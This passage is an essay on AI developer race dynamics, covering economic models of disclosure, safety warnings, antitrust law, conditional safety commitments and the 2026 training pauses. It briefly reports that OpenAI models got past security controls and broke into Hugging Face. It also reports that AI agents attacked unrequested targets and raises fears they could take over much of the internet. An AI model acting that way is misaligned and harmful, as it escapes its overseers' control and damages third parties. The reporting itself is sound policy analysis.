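A company that learns how far behind it is may also stop trying, which economists call the discouragement effect. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) studies a race to complete an innovation that might not be possible. A competitor's progress encourages the others by suggesting that the project can succeed, but it can also lead those who have fallen behind to put in less effort. OpenAI seems to have been more encouraged than discouraged when it heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems, since it immediately tried to solve them all.

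Discouragement could make a race safer, because a company that has given up on first place has no reason to cut testing to move faster. That fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that openness calms rivals who turn out to be far apart. But a leader that knows its rivals can see its effort may work harder to discourage them. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) analyses contests in which some players choose their effort after seeing what others have done. This information increases total effort, because when one player adds effort, later players reduce theirs by less than that amount. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) likewise finds that disclosure leads earlier players to work harder and later players to work less.

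These contests don't include safety, and more effort doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Discouragement is also probably weaker among AI developers than among contestants for a single prize, because a company that loses one round can compete in the next.

### Where the assumptions matter

Fudenberg and Koh's argument for stopping first works for any number of firms if everyone sees every stop immediately. The last active firm would stop, so the one before it can stop too, and so on back to the first. But a firm that is unsure about each rival should be even less sure that all of them will stop. If it gives each of four rivals an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four will is only 41%. Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that if each active firm added to the danger, one firm stopping could encourage the others to race for longer, because continuing would have become safer.

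In Gan's model with three developers, when one cuts its research from 50% of its computing power to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50% only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Each developer chooses a single research share for the whole period, so unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they can't respond to a stop as it happens.

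The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* restrain themselves because a disaster would end their own profits. But many serious accidents would harm the public far more than the company responsible. If a disaster cost the firms only half of their future profits, they would act as if the hazard rate were half as high. In the first example, they would continue until t = 20 instead of 10, and the chance of a disaster by then would be 98%. Liability laws that made companies pay for more of the harm could lead them to stop sooner.

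Stopping may also gain a firm little safety, because the technology that firms have already built may stay as dangerous as it was when they stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case a firm should compare its gain from advancing with how fast the hazard rate is rising, not with the hazard rate itself. In the first example, firms with a discount rate above 10% would then never stop, because they already face so much danger that a little more hardly changes their expected earnings.

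Both papers also assume the firms agree on the hazard rate, which no AI company can measure. Suppose one firm in the first example correctly believes it is 0.02t, while the other believes it is 0.01t. The second firm will continue until t = 20. The first would like both to stop at t = 10, but stopping alone would not reduce the danger, because the second would still be advancing the technology. The first firm therefore continues too, and the firm that underestimates the danger determines when both stop. Evidence that corrected the second firm's estimate would help, but faster detection wouldn't, because each firm can already see exactly what the other is doing.

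## What safety warnings and shared information tell competitors

A developer can publish evidence of a danger to correct a rival that underestimates it. But competitors who read that a model is dangerous also learn that its maker knows how to build it. They may become more careful because of the danger, or hurry because they seem to be behind.

### Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview

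On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to 11 large organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

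Competitors could learn about more than the danger. Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's capability by comparing it with its next-best model and saying that it had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tests. It also revealed part of its schedule, because it planned to try out new safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model first. Its decision to hold back Mythos Preview gave competitors information about its conduct. Google, a direct competitor, could use the model itself because it was one of the 11 organisations.

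Two weeks later, Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview cited in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026). On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had expanded its own programme of trusted access to its models for cybersecurity work, but it had started the programme on 5 February.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's warning caused the expansion or changed any of OpenAI's release dates. OpenAI may have decided on the expansion within a week, or may have planned it for months. Giving defenders more access also isn't the same as training stronger models sooner. To identify a real acceleration, Ding suggests comparing what a company did after a warning with its previous schedule, which outsiders rarely know.

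Altman's remark is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because he had a commercial reason to play down a rival's model. The independent developer Simon Willison titled his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing... sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and that it was adding about 150 organisations. The danger was evidently real, though warning about it could also have served as marketing.

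### Why an honest warning can hurry a rival

Ding models two developers. The first runs a safety test and privately learns whether it has found a danger, whether its research is advanced, and how burdensome it would be to publish a warning. The burden includes getting the evidence checked and removing details that attackers could use. The first developer can publish a warning only if it has found a danger, and it may stay silent instead. The second developer sees only whether there is a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

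A warning proves to the rival that there is a danger, which makes rushing less attractive. But it also leads the rival to think the first developer is more likely to be advanced, because advanced projects find dangers more often. In this model, an advanced developer is ahead but still within reach, so the rival gains more by speeding up.

Suppose that a share q of developers with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that the rival would want to accelerate only if the probability of facing an advanced developer were at least u. Warnings then sometimes cause the rival to accelerate if q is greater than u, but never otherwise.

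The first developer gains b from a warning. This includes the benefit to itself of a lower accident risk, since defenders can act, and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. If the rival accelerates, the first developer loses K, and K is larger for an advanced developer because it has a more valuable lead to lose. When the rival accelerates after a fraction x of warnings, the developer should warn if its reporting cost is below

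b − Kx.

Suppose q is 0.6, u is 0.5 and b is 2. An advanced developer loses 2 if the rival accelerates, and a less advanced one loses 1. Reporting costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5.

If the rival never accelerated, both types of developer would warn whenever their cost was below 2, which is 40% of the time. The rival would then put the chance that a warning came from an advanced developer at 60%, and would want to accelerate. But if it always accelerated, an advanced developer would lose everything it gained by warning, so only the less advanced would speak up. The rival would then have no reason to hurry. In equilibrium it accelerates just often enough to keep its belief at 50%, where it is indifferent. That fraction is b divided by

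K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u),

where K_H and K_L are the advanced and less advanced developers' losses. With these numbers the expression equals 4, so the rival accelerates after half of all warnings when b is 2.

| | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that warn after finding a danger | 10% | 20% |
| Less advanced developers that warn after finding a danger | 15% | 30% |
| Warnings per 100 dangers found | 12 | 24 |
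| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 25% | 50% |
| Rival's belief that the warning came from an advanced developer | 50% | 50% |
| Accelerations per 100 dangers found | 3 | 12 |

Advanced developers stay silent more often because they lose more when a rival speeds up. When b is 2, a developer with a reporting cost of 1.2 will warn if it is less advanced but not if it is advanced, given the same evidence of danger.

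Doubling the reward doubles the number of warnings but quadruples the number of accelerations. A higher reward attracts more developers of both types, and would increase the share who are advanced if the rival's behaviour stayed the same. But the rival accelerates more often, which discourages just enough advanced developers to bring its belief back to 50%. A regulator that checked only whether warnings remained accurate and came from equally advanced developers would miss the extra accelerations.

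The rival in this example chooses its pace at random, which real companies don't do. Ding gets a similar result when rivals differ in how costly acceleration is for them, except that their belief then rises slightly with the reward. When b is 1, the example also has an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because everyone expects the rival to accelerate after any warning. Ding argues that this equilibrium is less plausible than the one in the table, because a less advanced developer would have more to gain by warning.

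### Whether more warnings prevent accidents

In Ding's numerical illustration, defenders who act on a warning lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival's acceleration raises it by 4. With these figures, an average warning in the example above lowers the chance by 2 points when b is 1, so 12 warnings prevent 0.24 accidents per 100 dangers found. Doubling the reward, so that b is 2, doubles the number of warnings to 24 but halves the average reduction to 1 point, so the warnings still prevent 0.24 accidents. The most they can prevent is 0.27, when b is 1.5.

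Ding also shows that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when the developer's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident. The developer pays for the report, may lose some of its lead, and would itself suffer from an accident. It therefore warns only if the defenders' work lowers the risk more than a faster rival raises it.

That guarantee disappears when a warning also brings publicity, legal protection or a subsidy, so Altman's criticism matters even if Anthropic's warning was accurate. If Anthropic expected the announcement to win customers, its willingness to go ahead is weaker evidence that the announcement made people safer. The guarantee can also fail when a warning protects the company's own users but endangers other people by speeding up the race.

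### When news of a lead discourages rivals

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek and Kováč, 2026) studies when a firm can discourage a rival from continuing its research by revealing its own progress. Ding notes that this also happens in his model if the rival can no longer catch up with an advanced developer. The rival would then gain less by accelerating, and advanced developers would have more reason to speak than less advanced ones.

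The assumption that rivals can still catch up fits the Mythos case better. Anthropic wrote in April that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, so it apparently didn't expect to keep its lead. A small developer with far less computing power might still have given up.

### Warnings that only defenders see

A developer could also send its evidence to defenders confidentially. Suppose in the example a public warning is worth 2 to the developer and a confidential report is worth 1.8, because the report reaches fewer defenders. An advanced developer, which loses 2 if the rival accelerates, then prefers the confidential report if the rival accelerates after more than 10% of public warnings, because the expected loss from a public warning exceeds the 0.2 difference in value.

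The rival therefore accelerates after 10% of public warnings, down from 50%. If it accelerated more often, every advanced developer would switch to confidential reports, and the remaining public warnings would give the rival no reason to hurry. Developers now report about 37 of every 100 dangers they find, up from 24, and make around 30 of those reports public. The rival accelerates 3 times per 100 dangers found, down from 12. After a public warning, it still believes there is a 50% chance that the developer is advanced.

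In another equilibrium of the example, developers report only confidentially. They report 36 of every 100 dangers, and the rival never accelerates because it never hears about these dangers. In Ding's own illustration, public warnings and a confidential channel together reduce accident risk more than six times as much as public warnings alone.

These results assume that confidential reports never reach the rival. That is hard to ensure when defenders include dozens of companies, and Google's part in Project Glasswing shows that a defender can also be a competitor. In April, Anthropic combined public and confidential disclosure by announcing that it had found flaws but giving the details of unrepaired ones only to the people who could fix them. For many of these, it also published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing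 the flaw now.

### One company redacts and another publishes

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about evidence of how fast they were progressing. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data, but to avoid helping competitors it redacted most of the key evidence from the assessment METR published on 5 November.

METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

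A rival could learn from METR's assessments that Anthropic was speeding up, but not how. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In Gan's model, this kind of news leaves the leader's head start intact and does not ease the race.

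On 22 November OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the record gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern, and proposed using loss to compare developers.

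The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They left out an internal model that also appears on the published chart. That model's result gave rivals a rare measurement of OpenAI's internal capability gap, but not a launch date.

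Rivals can't easily use the record to tell whether they are ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers' losses aren't directly comparable, because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns in later training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and in between developed reasoning models, which improved mostly through later training. A competitor that judged OpenAI by loss alone would have thought OpenAI had made no progress. OpenAI also tested its models on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden change in trend might come from the way OpenAI measured it.

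The two companies' choices were more alike than they look. OpenAI published a result without the methods behind it, and Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions suggests that some of the removed evidence would have helped others work faster. But outsiders can't check that reason. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspected that the redacted evidence included Anthropic's own loss figures, though he said he had no private information (quoted in Mowshowitz). If he is right, Anthropic withheld almost exactly what OpenAI published 17 days later.

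OpenAI also published when its record looked impressive. A year earlier, the same chart would have been nearly flat, and companies have less reason to share a flat chart. If only companies with impressive results publish, competitors will see mostly alarming reports about one another.

### Public reports, private exchange and trusted intermediaries

Outside experts can find mistakes in public reports, but every competitor can read them too. Developers can limit what competitors gain by publishing test results without training methods, or by waiting until launch day, when customers can measure the model's abilities anyway. Waiting makes a report less useful to defenders, who may need months to prepare.

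Companies can instead exchange information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This suits problems that several developers share, such as a trick that gets past many models' safeguards, but is much less suited to warnings about a company's own new capabilities. Ding's confidential channel works because the rival can't see the reports, whereas the Forum's members include the rivals. A developer that warned only the Forum's members would reveal about as much to competitors as it would with a public warning, and would reach fewer defenders.

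A trusted third party can examine the evidence and release only a summary. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed an early warning system of this kind for advanced AI. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public organisations might be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

What competitors learn depends on the type of summary. If an evaluator reports that every developer has completed the tests in its safety framework, competitors learn about conduct but little about capability. A ranking of unreleased models would tell them about capability but little about conduct. Averages partly reveal rivals' scores, because each company knows its own. If three developers average 60 and one scored 50, that developer can work out that the other two average 65. With only two developers, each could calculate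 the other's exact score.

An intermediary could also correct false rumours about launches, like the one that hurried OpenAI in 2022. But if it denied every false rumour, staying silent about one would confirm it. It could avoid this by commenting only on dates set in advance, or only about safety testing. Scheduled comments would have been of little use to OpenAI's executives, who gave their staff just two weeks to launch.

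Unlike METR, a government office can require companies to report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Starting in 2027, the office must also publish an annual report that combines information about incidents without naming the companies. Readers may often be able to guess which company was involved, since few companies train frontier models. A government that holds secrets from every developer is also an attractive target for spies, because a leak could expose all of them instead of one company.

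### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits, and they might treat a joint delay of new models the same way. They are more lenient about exchanges of information, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. An exchange is riskier if it concerns future plans rather than past results, and if the market has few sellers. Such an exchange can also serve as evidence of a secret agreement.

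Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Competitors can also break the law by agreeing to delay a technology. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a Justice Department suit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

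American companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), withdrew their guidelines and referred companies to the statutes and court decisions.

The usual antitrust safeguards for sharing information fit frontier AI poorly. A policy that US antitrust agencies withdrew in 2023 protected exchanges of price and cost data in health care if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none accounting for more than 25% of any figure. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, and three-month-old launch plans may describe a model that its maker has already replaced.

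Companies that want to work together on safety can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge their plan. They can also register joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits the damages they might have to pay in an antitrust suit. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

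That debate began in earnest in September 2026, when Dario Amodei wrote in his essay calling for a slower pace that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

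On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They argue that a slowdown could harm paying customers, and they seek triple damages and an injunction, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The allegations are unproven, and a court could find that each company was stating its own view. But any lawyer advising a developer on what to share with a rival now has to take the suit into account.

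FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The officials' suspicion isn't unreasonable, because leading companies could use a joint slowdown to protect their position as well as the public.

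European Union law is at least as strict about launch plans. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, exchanges about companies' intended commercial strategies and future product characteristics can break the law by their nature, so the Commission need not prove that customers suffered. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2009 case about mobile phone companies that a single meeting can be enough to break the law.

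Companies can defend an agreement if it brings benefits that customers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers might be able to justify a joint safety test on these grounds, but a common launch date would be harder to justify. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the arrangement. The agreement held back a technology that would have protected the public, and AI companies would have to prove their claim that coordination between them protects the public instead.

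Both legal systems therefore leave developers fairly free to share safety methods and vulnerabilities, but make it legally risky for them to exchange launch dates in private. A launch date is often what a worried competitor most needs to know. In November 2022, Anthropic could not safely have called OpenAI to compare schedules, but it could have decided on its own to wait and said so publicly. Public statements also carry some risk, because the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies can use them to coordinate.

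## Safety commitments and pauses that depend on what rivals do

A company that can't safely discuss launch dates with a competitor can still announce in advance how it will respond to what competitors do. The largest developers have done this in their safety policies by making conditional commitments, which are safety promises whose content depends on what rivals do or how close they are. To apply one, a company has to estimate something about its competitors.

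### Four promises and what they require a company to know

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most demanding of these promises. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and it worried that the last stage of building AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

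OpenAI would therefore have to forecast a rival's success as well as judge its values, and a small disagreement about the forecast could decide whether it stops. If the rival has a 25% chance of succeeding in each year, its chance over two years is 44% and OpenAI would carry on, but a yearly chance of 35% gives 58%, and OpenAI would stop. Since stopping would mean giving up the company's main business, its leaders have a strong reason to prefer the lower estimate.

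It isn't clear that the promise still stands. OpenAI kept the Charter when it restructured in 2025, but its chief executive left the promise out of *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of the company's principles released in April 2026. Euronews (2026) pointed out the omission. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't specify what would start such a period or commit OpenAI to stepping aside. He also promises openness about how and why the company's principles change, but doesn't explain this omission.

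The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Because the clause applies only after a release, OpenAI doesn't have to forecast the rival's progress. But it would have to judge the rival's safeguards from the outside, by trying to get past them.

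In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. It now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

Whether a company is leading depends on what it measures. In September 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, customers were moving their spending to OpenAI's Astra, and both companies had stronger models that they had not released. Suppose a company will delay a release only if it estimates its lead at more than two months, and its true lead is three months. If its estimates are right on average and normally distributed with a standard deviation of two months, they will exceed the two-month threshold 69%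 of the time. If it also overestimates its rivals' progress by two months on average, that falls to 31%.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, has the loosest wording. It treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. Google's adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same, but the framework doesn't specify how many would be enough.

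In all four cases the company judges its rivals itself, and the two possible errors have different costs.

| Policy | What the company must estimate | If the estimate is too high | If the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival's chance of reaching AGI soon | OpenAI gives up too early | OpenAI keeps racing in the last stage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The strength of a rival's safeguards | OpenAI keeps stronger safeguards than it has to | OpenAI weakens its safeguards without good reason |
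| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's own lead | Anthropic delays while a rival overtakes it | Anthropic skips a delay it could have afforded |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | How well other developers protect similar models | Google pays for protections that achieve less than it expects | Google may drop protections that would have helped |

Under the last three policies, a company that is too cautious mostly hurts itself, but much of the harm from being too lax falls on the public. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore want more evidence before it delays a model than before it relaxes a safeguard. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing safeguards partly correct for this by requiring the company to disclose the change and explain it.

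### Why a company might not want to be careful alone

The best argument for conditional promises is that one company's restraint may achieve little. Suppose four developers have equally dangerous models and each has a 20% chance of losing its model to thieves. The chance that thieves get at least one model is 59%. If one developer spends heavily on security and cuts its own chance to 1%, the overall chance falls only to 49%. If all four do so, it falls to 4%. Gan's model of three developers gave a similar result for slowing down. One developer's near-total halt achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

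A careful company that falls behind may also lose its influence over customers, lawmakers and other developers. Dario Amodei uses this argument in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that Anthropic is better able to pull other companies towards safer practices when it leads, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an example of news about a company's conduct making rivals more careful, but it comes from an executive describing his own company's influence.

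Conditional promises may also be more believable. If competitors expect a company to break an unconditional promise as soon as keeping it hurts the business, the promise won't affect their plans. They might give more weight to a narrower promise that the company could realistically keep.

### When each company can cite another

The main objection is that a company looking for a careless rival will usually find one. If it has seven careful rivals and an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one as careless, it has a 52% chance of misjudging at least one. Its leaders may also honestly believe the evidence that suits them.

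If several companies have such clauses, a company that weakens its safeguards because it underestimates a rival's can give that rival a reason to weaken its own. Suppose two companies' safeguards both score 10 on some scale. Each company thinks the other's safeguards are 2 points weaker than they are, and each is willing to stay just 1 point above its estimate of the other. The first company estimates its rival at 8 and drops to 9. The second then estimates the first at 7 and drops to 8. The first now estimates the second at 6 and drops to 7, and so on. At every step, both can sincerely say that they are the more careful company. If they could measure each other's safeguards accurately, neither could lower its own below 10, because OpenAI's rule requires a company to stay above its rival.

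Better information about rivals' conduct would therefore make these clauses much safer, but the effect of better information about their capabilities is less certain. Anthropic could learn that it has a lead and should use it to delay, or that the lead it was counting on doesn't exist.

The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* that the two companies had nearly agreed to test each other's models. The tests would have given each company better information about the other. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the deal reached the contracts stage before the companies dropped it. One failed contract can't establish Ehsan's broader claim that the collapse reflects a trap no voluntary safety agreement can escape. Without the deal, though, each company was left to judge the other mostly from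 public evidence.

### OpenAI slows down in August

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI paused training twice after its models got past security controls, in one case breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The first public sign came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it was slowing down its upcoming Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August the company announced broader measures, which *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety.

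OpenAI paused only part of its training. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to tighten and test the models' training environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

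Competitors could see that Astra was not yet on sale, but not which training runs had stopped. They also learned that OpenAI had a model strong enough to worry its own safety staff, which might have alarmed them as much as the delay reassured them. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the measures, in the same 72 hours as three rivals' new models, so the slowdown did not visibly reduce competition over launches.

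### The call for everyone to slow down

Altman then told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with other developers, though agreement could be hard to reach. Siddiqui (2026) describes the meeting in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, citing a Bloomberg report of 11 September. OpenAI had raised a similar idea in 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

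The next day, Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also worried by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the break-in had been its own.

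Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose a halt. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers had models worth studying. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones.

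His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its competitors did. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check training as well as finished models, report incidents, and verify that a company was keeping its promises. Fudenberg and Koh recommend much the same arrangement. It would shorten the detection lag only if the evaluators could tell competitors what they saw.

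Rivals quickly welcomed the essay. Altman supported it that weekend, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, and Elon Musk also responded favourably. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, wrote that the call was gaining traction among the leaders of the largest AI companies. However, a company gives up nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down until it has to slow down itself.

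Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could make the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. That gives Anthropic's competitors the same reason as the officials to doubt the proposal, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. The leader also risks the least by slowing down, which is why Anthropic's own policy calls for it to delay when it is ahead.

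Despite the calls, both Anthropic and OpenAI launched models ten days after the essay. Anthropic's mainly matched its flagship at a lower price, so the release was arguably consistent with slowing the growth of capabilities. But a competitor deciding whether to trust Anthropic to show restraint would probably have noticed the launch as well as the essay.

### OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's delay

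OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days in September. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported on 27 September that the company said it had stopped training its latest models. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna only five days earlier, so customers may not have noticed the pause.

OpenAI acknowledged that slowing down put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, but outsiders would need its internal schedule to estimate how much it lost from the pause. It may have made up part of the loss, because many chips used for training can also serve customers. Siddiqui reported that earlier that month OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was so short of computing power. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the pause.

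On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. It had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay followed no particular incident, and Amodei called it proactive.

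Competitors who believed the announcement knew that Anthropic could not release a model built on the new pretraining until some time after January. But Anthropic could still release models it had already pretrained, and improve them with further training, so the announcement couldn't reassure competitors about the next few weeks.

Rivals could not easily check the delay either, since Anthropic's data centres would be busy whether or not it delayed. But by November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei's second essay explains. If those evaluators confirm the delay, competitors won't have to rely on Anthropic's word. OpenAI's pauses had no comparable confirmation, though its competitors might have heard about them from departing employees.

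Later the same day, OpenAI published its own proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, company president Greg Brockman and others. The proposals called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and offered a starting point for shared safety standards. But they also praised competition for driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Lotz reported no matching delay by OpenAI, and a day later Gangwar was still asking whether any other company would follow Anthropic.

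It is too early to tell whether any will. The two companies have each slowed some of their work, at different times and for their own reasons. This is some evidence that a developer will accept a delay before its rivals do, but much weaker evidence that one company's delay leads another to wait. A rival also has less reason to follow a pause of 11 days or six weeks than a permanent stop, as in Fudenberg and Koh's first model, because it knows the other company will soon start again.

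### When a government affects the date

A government can also take some control over a developer's launch date. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

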